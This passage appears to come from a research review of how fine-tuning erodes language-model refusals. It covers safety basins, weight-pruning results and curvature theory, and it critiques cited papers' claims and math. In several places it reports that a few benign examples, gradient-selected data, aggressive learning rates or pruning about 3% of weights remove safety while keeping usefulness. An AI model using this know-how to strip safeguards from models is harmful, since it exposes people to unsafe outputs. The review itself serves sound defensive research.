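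The fine-tuning path also affects how much performance a sensitive model loses. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026) again reports that performance after ordinary fine-tuning fell as the pretraining budget grew. The decline was smaller when training shifted gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss, and mixing in a fixed share of pretraining data also helped. The starting weights were just as sensitive with these methods, so the gain must come from where fine-tuning moved them.

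## How concentrated safety loss is

Safety loss can be concentrated in two senses. A model might keep refusing harmful requests as its weights change, then stop almost all at once. Or its refusals might depend on only a small share of its weights or weight-space directions. Researchers have claimed that both happen in language models, usually adding that other abilities are less fragile.

### The safety basin

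Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four chat models with seven or eight billion weights each (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna). They moved each model's weights along a layer-normalized random direction by a multiple $\alpha$ between −0.5 and 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the change to each layer has a tenth of the norm of that layer's weights. At each value of $\alpha$ tested, the model answered 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, and a program counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no refusal phrase.

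Near the original weights, the attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed. Further out, it rose abruptly to about 100%. Peng and colleagues called the flat region a safety basin. They saw the same shape with a safety classifier in place of the phrase list and with a second set of requests. The basin was wider in the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 than in the smaller one. Chen and colleagues later found that the basins of Qwen2.5-32B were nearly twice as wide as those of Qwen2.5-7B.

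A phrase list would also count gibberish as unsafe, so Peng and colleagues checked whether Llama-2 still wrote fluently, and it did up to about $|\alpha| = 0.4$. In their sample answers at $\alpha = -0.25$, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem but complied with a request about computer viruses. At $\alpha = 0.25$, it refused that request but wrote that the arithmetic problem was unclear. These are single answers, but they suggest that the order in which a model loses its abilities can depend on which way the weights move along a line. A purely quadratic loss would rise equally on both sides, so slopes or higher-order terms probably matter at this distance.

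To summarize a basin in one number, Peng and colleagues defined the VISAGE score:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100 - \mathrm{ASR}(\alpha)\big], \quad \text{where } \mathrm{ASR}(\alpha) < 100$$

They average it over three random directions. The condition on the right leaves out every point where all the harmful requests succeed. A model whose ASR is zero up to $|\alpha| = 0.1$ and 100 beyond that would therefore get the same perfect score as one whose basin extends to 0.4. If those points were included, the two models would score 20 and 80. So VISAGE measures the basin's depth much more than its width, and Peng and colleagues describe it as an average depth.

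With Llama-2's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), Llama-3 scored 90.4 and Llama-2 scored 85.3. With their own default prompts, Mistral scored 82.0 and Vicuna scored 77.4. Removing the default prompt from an earlier Mistral model cut its score from 74.1 to 20.8, so a safety basin depends on both the model and its prompt.

Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE as a predictor of how much safety a model will lose in fine-tuning, but the evidence is thin. They fine-tuned two models on ten harmful examples. The attack success rate (ASR) rose to 85.2% in Llama-2 and to 89.2% in Vicuna, which had the lower VISAGE score. These rates differ by only four points, and both models had lost most of their safety. Later work still uses the score for evaluation. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, reports a VISAGE score of 56.1 for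 its repaired version of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, higher than the alternatives it tested.

### Is the step special to safety?

Peng and colleagues contrast the abrupt drop in safety with a gradual decline in capability, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still repeats the contrast. The original evidence comes from one model, Llama-2-7B-chat, moved along one random direction and tested on three subjects from MMLU. In abstract algebra, which has only 100 questions, the score peaked at $\alpha = 0.2$ rather than at the original weights. If noise randomly switches 20 answers between right and wrong, the score typically moves by four or five points.

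Chen and colleagues also found basins for other abilities, which is evidence against this contrast. In Qwen2.5-7B, the completely flat part of the curve ended at a noise scale of 0.001 for safety, compared with 0.0015 for mathematics and MMLU. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the likelihood-based scoring in the benchmark that Peng and colleagues used.

That can't be the whole explanation if the benchmark was scored in the usual way, because MMLU normally marks the model's most probable choice right or wrong, which is also a threshold. The spread of the margins may matter more. Suppose each unit of noise length lowers every answer's margin by 1. The refusal margins average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, because the harmful requests are all blunt and similar. The margins on a knowledge test average 3 with a standard deviation of 5, because it mixes easy questions with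 ones the model gets wrong. After 4, 5 and 6 units of noise, the model refuses 98%, 50% and 2% of the harmful requests, while its knowledge score falls from 73% without noise to 42%, 34% and 27%. Refusals drop much more suddenly, although every answer is equally sensitive to the noise. Plotting the log-odds of refusing along the same line would show how much of the drop reflects a sudden change in the model rather than the effect of the threshold.

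Some non-random directions mainly damage safety. In the later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues revise their early result for fine-tuning on harmful examples and report that only safety collapsed along that line, while the mathematics, coding and general scores stayed intact. They also followed the gradients from two sets of coding examples, one with hidden security flaws and one without. The MMLU basin was about equally wide along both, but the safety basin was much narrower along the gradient from the flawed code. Whether safety is unusual in this respect depends on whether equally short steps can destroy another ability alone, such as mathematics.

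### A small share of the weights

Wei et al. (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that about 3% of the weights in Llama-2 chat models matter disproportionately for refusals. Without them the models became unsafe but remained useful. In a seven-billion-weight model, 3% is still roughly 200 million weights. The number of directions that matter can't be inferred from this figure, since a single direction can involve every weight.

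Holding these weights nearly fixed did not protect the models from fine-tuning on harmful data. Other weights can evidently produce the same change in behavior, just as changing $w_1$ can change the product $w_1 w_2$ when $w_2$ is frozen.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, tested whether a few neurons account for most of the worst-case loss of safety. They trained a linear classifier to separate safe from unsafe responses using the model's internal state. Then they ranked the neurons in the feed-forward layers by how closely their output vectors aligned with the classifier's direction. Perturbing the top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case rise in a safety-training loss. Perturbing the same number of random neurons accounted for far less.

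The comparison with random neurons shows that not just any small group of neurons would have the same effect. It doesn't show that safety is more concentrated than other abilities, which would require a matching test with, for example, a mathematics loss. General ability can be extremely concentrated too, since setting one "super weight" to zero reduced Llama-7B to guessing.

Refusals could still plausibly depend on less of the network. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* proposes that safety training mostly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it. A two-way choice can depend on a single margin, whereas solving a mathematics problem involves many.

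### What 100 harmless examples do

Guo and colleagues made the most direct comparison of safety and capability after benign fine-tuning. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained copies of each on 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples. After this training, both versions had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, as judged by another language model. The researchers then fine-tuned every version on 100 or 5,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The run with 100 examples took only 25 training steps.

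| Model and extra safety training | ASR before | After 100 | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, 256 examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama, 10,000 examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, 256 examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 74.0 | 70.9 | 49.3 |
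| Qwen, 10,000 examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 73.7 | 68.7 | 48.5 |

The loss of safety was large in every case. It also appeared when Dolly replaced Alpaca, and in a Llama model that learned to refuse through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. That model's ASR rose from 0% to 67.0% after training on 100 examples. The choice of examples made a difference, but even the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those from harmful data raised the ASR above 52% in every version of Llama.

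Guo and colleagues describe the damage to capability as limited, which fits Qwen much better than Llama. MMLU has four choices per question, so guessing scores 25%. After 100 examples, the Llama model with 256 safety examples lost 14 points, or a third of its lead over guessing. The equivalent Qwen model lost 3 points, or 6% of its lead. After 5,000 examples, all the Llama versions scored close to the guessing level, so by then the damage was hardly specific to safety.

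A second comparison used abilities that the models had also practiced in fine-tuning. Llama scored 92.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, before training on it and 90.9% afterward, so this was not a newly learned skill. Training on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered the score to 77.4%, a drop of 13.5 points (the paper's text gives about 10%). Qwen's knowledge of a set of news articles is a better comparison for newly trained refusals. Training raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4, and 100 Alpaca examples removed only 1.5 of the 7.3 points gained. This supports the claim that safety is easier to lose, at least in Qwen.

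#### Comparing ASR with accuracy

A 60-point rise in ASR and a 14-point fall in accuracy are not directly comparable. When a model's ASR starts at 0%, every changed verdict raises it. On MMLU, some wrong answers become right and offset some of the losses. If 30% of the switches between right and wrong are improvements, a net loss of 14 points means that 35% of the answers switched.

The choice of safety test matters as well. On HEx-PHI, the Llama model given extra safety training on 10,000 examples was far less safe after fine-tuning than the original chat model. On StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, the original model gave safe responses 44.8% of the time. The extra safety training raised this to 90.5%, and fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered it to 47.0%, still slightly above the original model's rate.

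Measuring the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, on both harmful requests and MMLU questions, would show on a common scale which outputs changed more. It would not show which changes were harmful, so the scores would still be necessary.

### Did the safety geometry change?

Guo and colleagues explain the collapse through the empirical Fisher, an approximation that uses gradients on fixed answers. They computed it for each module, once from 100 harmful requests with refusals as answers and once from 100 SciQ questions. In the baseline model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27.1% for science. The top five made up 65.7% for safety and 51.6% for science. A rule of thumb for counting meaningful eigenvalues gave a rank of 8 for safety and 11 for science.

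With 100 inputs, neither matrix could have had a rank above 100, so low rank by itself means little. The difference between the two shares is more informative, but it mostly reflects how similar the gradients are. Take 100 gradients of equal length in which every pair has the same cosine similarity $c$. The largest eigenvalue's share of the top 64 is then

$$\frac{1 + 99c}{64 + 36c}$$

A share of 0.491 corresponds to $c = 0.37$, and 0.271 corresponds to $c = 0.18$. The stock phrases in refusals could explain that gap even if safety were no more fragile.

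The extra safety training had flattened the safety matrix. After 100 Alpaca examples, the largest eigenvalue in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward block's output, rose 11.2-fold, compared with only 1.2-fold for science questions.

Growing confidence in the refusals could explain much of the earlier flattening, and falling confidence would have the opposite effect. In the one-weight logistic example, the empirical Fisher rises 11.2-fold if the probability of the refusal falls from 0.95 to 0.83. The observed rise could therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. But lower confidence can't be the whole explanation, because it alone would raise the Fisher in all layers together, and the middle layers became flatter.

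If safety curvature really fell 100-fold, the weights could move about ten times as far in the worst direction for the same damage. Yet in the table of ASRs, 100 Alpaca examples still raised the flattened Llama model's ASR to 59.6%, compared with 75.4% for the model without the extra training. In Qwen, the version with 10,000 safety examples was slightly less safe than the version with none. Either the flattening is largely an artifact of confidence, or the largest eigenvalue does not determine how much fine-tuning reduces safety.

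### Refusals that are overridden but not erased

Guo and colleagues also examined Llama's internal state as it began to answer harmful requests. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its internal state after each layer, to compare the scores of words that open a refusal with those of words that open a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

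They then used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one model into another. Copying the aligned model's state after the last layer into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the gap between the refusal and compliance scores. They conclude that the last layer is the dominant cause of the change. But the model computes those scores directly from that state, so copying it would restore nearly all of the gap for any behavior, wherever in the network the difference arose. Patching earlier layers is more informative. The effect grew with depth, which suggests that much of the change happens in the later layers.

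Restoring safety also took few examples. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing the weights, lowered the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256.

The authors infer that the model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer connects that recognition to refusing. The logit-lens result fits this, but fast recovery alone is weaker evidence. Ten examples might teach a model to refuse nearly everything, and MMLU would not reveal this when the score depends only on the probabilities of the listed choices. Starting an answer with an apology also makes a refusal likely to follow, even for a harmless question. Measuring how often the recovered models refuse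 harmless requests would show whether they distinguish them from harmful ones.

### Does flattening keep a model safe?

If high curvature makes safety fragile, training methods that avoid sharp regions should protect it. Guo and colleagues tested LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM). The results below, in percent, are for the models with 10,000 safety examples.

| Fine-tuning method | Llama ASR after 100 | After 5,000 | Llama MMLU after 100 | After 5,000 | Qwen ASR after 100 | After 5,000 |
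|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 59.6 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 27.6 | 67.5 | 57.6 |
| LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 2.5 | 16.7 |
| ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 | 53.2 | 35.8 | 24.5 | 34.2 |

LoRA helped far more than ASAM, and both offered less protection after 5,000 examples. By then, ASAM no longer helped the Qwen model without extra safety training, where the ASR was 60.3% with ASAM and 57.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.

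Guo and colleagues attribute the protection to lower sharpness in the last layers. They infer this from the lower ASR rather than from measured curvature in the LoRA and ASAM models. LoRA also preserved nearly all of Llama's MMLU score, so it may have changed the model less in every respect. Comparing methods at equal success on the new task, as Watts and colleagues did for SAM and forgetting, would test this. The runs also differed in learning rate and batch size. With 100 examples, ASAM took twice as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning, which may have hidden some of ASAM's benefit.

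Yang and colleagues apply the idea during safety training instead. Their method, ShaPO, is a form of SAM that perturbs only the 1% of neurons most closely aligned with their safety classifier but still updates all the weights. They compared perturbing these neurons with perturbing random neurons and perturbing all weights in Llama-3-8B, using DPO as the underlying method.

| Weights that SAM perturbs | ASR on familiar kinds of request | Average ASR on four other benchmarks |
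|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 26.6% | 28.8% |
| Random neurons | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| All weights | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Selected neurons | 27.3% | 26.3% |

Perturbing only the selected neurons gave slightly better results than perturbing all weights on the other benchmarks, and slightly worse results on familiar requests. Under a second judge model, the selected neurons scored one point better than all weights on the other benchmarks. This is consistent with a small group of neurons accounting for most of the benefit, but the benefit is small. ShaPO's headline results are much better, with attack success rates near 1%, but so are those of Dr.DPO, which is designed to handle unreliable training data and has no sharpness term.

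Yang and colleagues also report that the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell from 25.2 in the original model to 15.0 with DPO, 9.5 with Dr.DPO and 6.2 with ShaPO, while safety improved in the same order. Confidence could again explain much of this. If they computed the eigenvalue on DPO's loss, which is logistic, the curvature contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability DPO assigns to the safer of two answers. By construction, $p$ is 0.5 before training. If it rises to 0.93, the factor falls about fourfold, as the eigenvalue did between the original model and ShaPO.

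ShaPO was tested on new kinds of request and with mislabeled training data, but not by fine-tuning the finished model on harmless examples. We therefore don't know whether the model would stay safe after the 25 training steps that made the other models unsafe.

It is also unclear how any of this changes with scale. Guo and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used models of at most about eight billion weights. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search for critical weights to newer models, including one with 30 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token. It adds noise to the highest-ranked 0.1% to 5% of weights and compares the result with adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen weights. Larger models have wider basins, but those basins describe random directions, so a model could tolerate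 more random noise and still lose its refusals after a short run of fine-tuning.

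## Why harmless fine-tuning reaches safety-sensitive directions

A random step in billions of dimensions almost entirely misses any small set of sensitive directions, but fine-tuning on harmless data can greatly reduce a model's safety while moving its weights only a short distance. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found that random noise of 0.004 per weight wiped out a model's safety. In a model with seven billion weights, that noise has a length of about 335. Their plot of fine-tuned models extends to a weight distance of only about 6, yet some of those models have attack success rates around 40%. If this is ordinary Euclidean distance, fine-tuning did serious damage with a step over 50 times shorter than the noise, so the curvature along that step must have been roughly a thousand times the average or more. Researchers disagree about why training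 moves in such directions.

### A path that bends

M. Springer and colleagues blame the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Let $g$ be the gradient of that loss at the original weights and $H$ its Hessian. Let $F$ be the Fisher matrix for safety, and let $P$ project onto the sensitive subspace, the span of $F$'s top $d$ eigenvectors. The theory has three premises, which together make up the alignment instability condition:

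1. Low-rank sensitivity: the top $d$ eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Initial orthogonality: the gradient starts out almost perpendicular to the sensitive subspace, with $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
3. Curvature coupling: $\|F^{1/2} P H g\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

The third premise concerns how the path bends. If training follows the gradient downhill in small steps, the weights after time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps) have moved by

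$$\Delta\theta \approx -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\, H g$$

The first term continues in the initial direction. The second term appears because the gradient changes as the weights move, and it can point into the sensitive subspace even if $g$ does not.

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, that both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is $-x - xy$ and the safety loss is $50y^2$, so $y$ is the only sensitive direction, with curvature 100. At first the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, and training moves only $x$. Once $x$ is positive, raising $y$ lowers the fine-tuning loss through the term $-xy$. After a short training time $t$, $x \approx t$ and $y \approx t^2/2$, so the safety loss is about $50\,(t^2/2)^2 = 12.5\,t^4$. This is 0.00125 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $t = 0.2$, so doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16.

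The theory predicts damage of about $\gamma^2 t^4/8$ early in training, where $\gamma$ is 10 in this example. If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start, the damage grows as $t^2$ instead. M. Springer and colleagues call these the second-order and first-order regimes.

One argument is that the fourth power explains why safety seems to fail suddenly, but the difference from a square law is fairly modest. Damage stays below a tenth of its final level for the first 56% of fine-tuning under a fourth-power law, compared with 32% under a square law. A thresholded measure such as attack success rate (ASR) can make the damage look sudden under either law.

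They also conclude that keeping updates out of the sensitive subspace offers only temporary protection. The example supports this for a defense that checks only the first gradient, since that check would find nothing wrong. But a method that removes the $y$ component from every step keeps $y$ at zero permanently, however strong the coupling. The same holds for any fixed sensitive subspace, and the main theorems assume a fixed one. This kind of defense fails only if the subspace rotates or the estimate of it is wrong.

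### Does the fourth-power law follow?

The proof combines two results. One says that the safety loss is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\|F^{1/2}P\Delta\theta\|^2 - C\|\Delta\theta\|^3$, where the cubic term allows for errors in the quadratic approximation. The other says that $\|F^{1/2}P\Delta\theta\|$ grows like $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2$. But the total displacement $\|\Delta\theta\|$ grows like $t\|g\|$, mostly outside the sensitive subspace, so together they give

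$$\text{safety loss} \;\gtrsim\; \tfrac{1}{8}\gamma^2 t^4 - C\|g\|^3 t^3$$

For small $t$, the cubic term is larger, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, since a KL divergence can't be negative. With $\gamma = 10$ and $C = \|g\| = 1$, the bound becomes positive only after $t = 0.08$. The theorem covers only sufficiently small $t$, and this range isn't guaranteed to reach 0.08. The published proof drops the cubic term in its last line.

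The conclusion itself can also fail. Suppose the safety loss in the example is $50\,(y - x^2/2)^2$ instead of $50y^2$. This is still a KL divergence, for a model that outputs a Gaussian number with variance 1 and mean $10\,(y - x^2/2)$. The Fisher matrix at the starting point and the fine-tuning loss are unchanged, so all three premises hold with the same $\gamma$. But the path $x \approx t$, $y \approx t^2/2$ now stays very close to the curve $y = x^2/2$, where the safety loss is zero. At $t = 0.1$ the safety loss is about 0.000000008 instead of 0.00125, and it grows as $t^8$.

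The proof would hold under the extra assumption that the error in the quadratic approximation is at most $C\,\|\Delta\theta\|\,\|P\Delta\theta\|^2$. The error would then depend on movement inside the sensitive subspace and grow only as $t^5$, which is smaller than $t^4$ early on. The original example satisfies this assumption, but the curved valley does not.

That repair is limited because it amounts to assuming that the valley floor is straight. M. Springer and colleagues themselves argue that a static picture fails because the sensitive subspace rotates during training. An appendix to their paper extends the theory to a rotating subspace, provided that $\gamma$ exceeds a constant reflecting the rotation. In the curved valley, both equal 10, so this condition fails. The appendix keeps the same cubic error term.

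It isn't clear how much the geometry changes in real models. According to *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models preserve the structure of their loss landscape for harmful content, which would suggest that the valley is straight. Guo and colleagues measured a sharp rise in the last layer's safety curvature, which suggests the opposite, although falling confidence in refusals could account for part of the rise.

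Even with the repair, the fourth-power term may be hard to detect. If the safety curvature along $x$ in the first example were 0.1, a thousandth of the curvature along $y$, it would add $0.05\,t^2$ to the damage. This is larger than the fourth-power term until $t$ reaches 0.063. A small initial overlap, which the second premise allows, has a similar effect. A real network has billions of slightly curved directions, so its damage could begin as $t^2$ even if the theory is right about the coupling.

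The paper's formula also has a smaller error, which is that it counts the safety curvature twice. The paper states that damage is proportional to $\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$, but $\gamma$ already includes the curvature through $F^{1/2}$. Doubling the curvature in the example doubles the damage but quadruples $\lambda\gamma^2$. The proof's last line has $\gamma^2 t^4$, without the extra $\lambda$.

The paper calls the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", which could be true only of models and datasets that meet all three conditions. In a later abstract, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), from the same group, word the claim more carefully. They call the conditions "sufficient to guarantee degradation" and write that curvature "can" cause the drift. One paper index lists this abstract under the unrelated title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*.

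### What the experiments measured

M. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets, both by updating all the weights and by using LoRA. A judge model then graded their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
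| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

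The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but summaries and math problems left Llama's grade unchanged under LoRA. When all the weights were trained, math problems did the most damage of the three ordinary datasets to Qwen and the least to Llama. A geometric theory can accommodate this difference between the models, because the sensitive directions depend on the model as well as the data.

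To test the geometry, they computed an overlap score. For each weight matrix, they took the change $\Delta W$ from fine-tuning, compressed it with the same random projection $R$ as the safety gradients, and computed

$$\text{overlap score} = \big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^\top F\, \big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ flattens the matrix into a list and $F$ is the compressed safety Fisher matrix. Up to a factor of two, this is the damage that the quadratic approximation predicts for that matrix.

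When all the weights were trained, the two bad-advice datasets scored similarly to the openly harmful one, and the ordinary datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca examples raised Llama's grade to 3.70, but M. Springer and colleagues found that the score for these examples wasn't clearly different from those of the ordinary datasets. They suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca data may explain this.

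This exception matters a lot because a geometric warning would be most useful for data that looks harmless, as the selected Alpaca examples do. Anyone who reads the bad-advice datasets can see what is wrong with them. The math problems may be another miss, since they are in the low-scoring group but harmed Qwen nearly as much as the selected examples did.

The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so it could be high just because training moved the weights further. The compression worsens this by raising the overlap expected by chance, about 4,000-fold in the case worked out earlier. Randomly flipping the signs of the entries in $\Delta W$ would test for this, because it keeps the update's length but scrambles its direction. If the scrambled updates ranked the datasets in the same order, the ranking would reflect how far the weights moved rather than in which direction.

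The score also can't be computed before fine-tuning, because it depends on $\Delta W$, although the paper says it requires only the fine-tuning data and a precomputed Fisher matrix. It could be useful as a replacement for a safety test after training, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to start.

Under LoRA, the scores showed no clear relation to harmfulness. M. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA creates new dominant directions in the weights, or that it amplifies the coupling so that a second-order score is needed. The second suggestion doesn't work as it stands, because the score uses the actual change in the weights, which already includes the effect of any bending in the training path. To second order, the damage from a given change doesn't depend on whether LoRA produced it. More likely, the updates were too large for the quadratic approximation, the module-by-module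 calculation missed interactions between modules, or the harmfulness grade doesn't track KL divergence.

None of this tests the coupling. A high overlap score shows that the weights ended up in sensitive directions, but they could have been moving that way from the first step. M. Springer and colleagues report neither the initial gradient's overlap with the sensitive subspace nor $\gamma$, and they don't trace damage over training time. They say that the second-order calculation takes too much computation, but $\gamma$ requires only one Hessian-vector product, $Hg$. The average of its squared dot products with the 100 safety gradients is $\|F^{1/2}Hg\|^2$. Restricting this to the top $d$ eigenvectors takes little extra work, and using $g$ in place of $Hg$ in the dot products would test the second premise.

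### Overlap from the first step

An older explanation is gradient conflict, in which some harmless examples have gradients that directly oppose safety. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) ranked ordinary training examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. The 100 selected Alpaca examples in the table come from this method. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the damage to outliers within harmless data.

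The table supports the idea that gradients matter. Among the Llama models with all weights trained, the selected examples raised the grade to 3.70, while the random ones raised it to 1.76, with the same number of examples and the same training settings. He and colleagues had selected the examples using an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, so part of the effect carries over between models. With LoRA, the effect did not carry over to Llama-3.2-3B, where the selected examples were slightly less harmful than the random ones.

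Unusual examples aren't necessary, though. The 100 least conflicting examples in Guo and colleagues' ranking still made Llama unsafe, if less so than random ones (an ASR of 54.2% against 83.0% in one version). First-order overlap could still explain this, because these examples rank low only relative to the rest of Alpaca. Every example in that dataset trains the model to do what the user asks. If this gives all the gradients a common component that works against refusing, the bottom 100 have it too.

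First-order overlap and curvature coupling should also change behavior at different rates. Doubling the length of a short training run should multiply the KL divergence on harmful requests by about 4 under first-order overlap and about 16 under curvature coupling. A tail of slightly sensitive directions would also give a factor of 4, so this test works best alongside a direct measurement of the first gradient's overlap.

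### Learning rate and batch size

The damage may also depend on how people train the model. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* warned that fine-tuning with improper settings can cause safety failures. It also found that training for more epochs (passes through the data) didn't necessarily make a model more harmful, perhaps because overfitting also makes a model worse at answering harmful requests. So even if the fourth-power law is correct, it could describe only the beginning of training.

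Kim and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches whose gradients they combined before each update. When slower settings reduced learning, they trained for more epochs. They rated usefulness from 1 to 10 with MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions. These are their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Method | ASR after Dolly | Usefulness | ASR after Alpaca | Usefulness |
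|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| L2 penalty | 14.4% | 3.81 | 18.5% | 4.13 |
| Best settings found | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |
| A-GEM, with extra safety data | 0.6% | 3.81 | 2.3% | 4.16 |

Better settings thus removed more than half of the unsafe answers without extra safety data. Kim and colleagues describe a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ as high and report that it kept the ASR high throughout training. Guo and colleagues used the same rate when they trained all the weights, and M. Springer and colleagues used it for Llama and twice that for Qwen. The three groups worked with different models, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but some of the largest losses of safety may reflect aggressive training.

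The evidence that the gentler runs learned just as much is weaker. MT-Bench tests general instruction-following, which the original chat model could already do, so a model that had learned almost nothing from Dolly might still score well. Comparing runs at the same loss on held-out Dolly examples would be a fairer test.

The weight-averaging result is also hard to explain from the method's formula. At each step, the method sets a running average to $\eta$ times its old value plus $1 - \eta$ times the current weights. With $\eta = 0.25$, the value Kim and colleagues recommend, the original model's share of the average falls below one in a million after ten steps. The average should be almost identical to the latest weights, yet the ASR fell from 16.0% to 2.7%. The actual procedure may keep the model closer to its starting point than the formula implies. Directly mixing the original weights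 into the fine-tuned model also lowered the ASR, with relatively little effect on usefulness.

Training settings affect how far and how noisily the weights move, but they don't explain why a movement of that length does so much harm. The L2 penalty, which restrains all directions equally, hardly helped. The most effective method was A-GEM, which compares each update with the gradient from stored safety examples and corrects any update that opposes it. This suggests that conflict with safety during training is an important part of the cause. The result doesn't distinguish between the two regimes, though, because A-GEM repeats the comparison throughout training and so would also catch a gradient that became harmful only later.

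Harmless fine-tuning on a large scale doesn't always make a model less safe, because the effect also depends on the data. Kim and colleagues also trained the model on ORCA, another public instruction dataset. The attack success rate was 0% after 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000.

### A pull back toward earlier training

Another possible explanation is that safety training makes only a shallow change to a model after much longer pre-training, and later training lets the model revert to its earlier behavior. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes one version of this, called "elasticity", in which a model reverts quickly because it was pre-trained on so much data.

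In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) used a model's training history to define a "reversion direction" and measured how far the model's internal activations moved along it during fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the model's drift and this direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. All 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions in activation space.

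Comparing drift with random directions is a weak test, because activations tend to vary much more in some directions than in others. Even unrelated training could therefore produce drift that looks far from random. A better comparison would be the drift caused by random weight changes of the same length.

Poppi and Lukas got stronger evidence by blocking movement along the reversion direction. The final cosine similarity after 100 steps changed from 0.65 to −0.21, and the share of harmful answers fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. So movement along this direction seems to cause a good part of the damage. But the model still gave harmful answers 8.5% of the time after drifting slightly the opposite way, and Poppi and Lukas don't claim that this is the only direction that matters for safety.

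Poppi and Lukas measured the cosine of 0.43 after one update in activation space, while M. Springer and colleagues assume initial orthogonality in weight space. Both can hold because a small weight change can shift activations strongly in one direction even if most of the weight change is in directions that contribute little to that shift.

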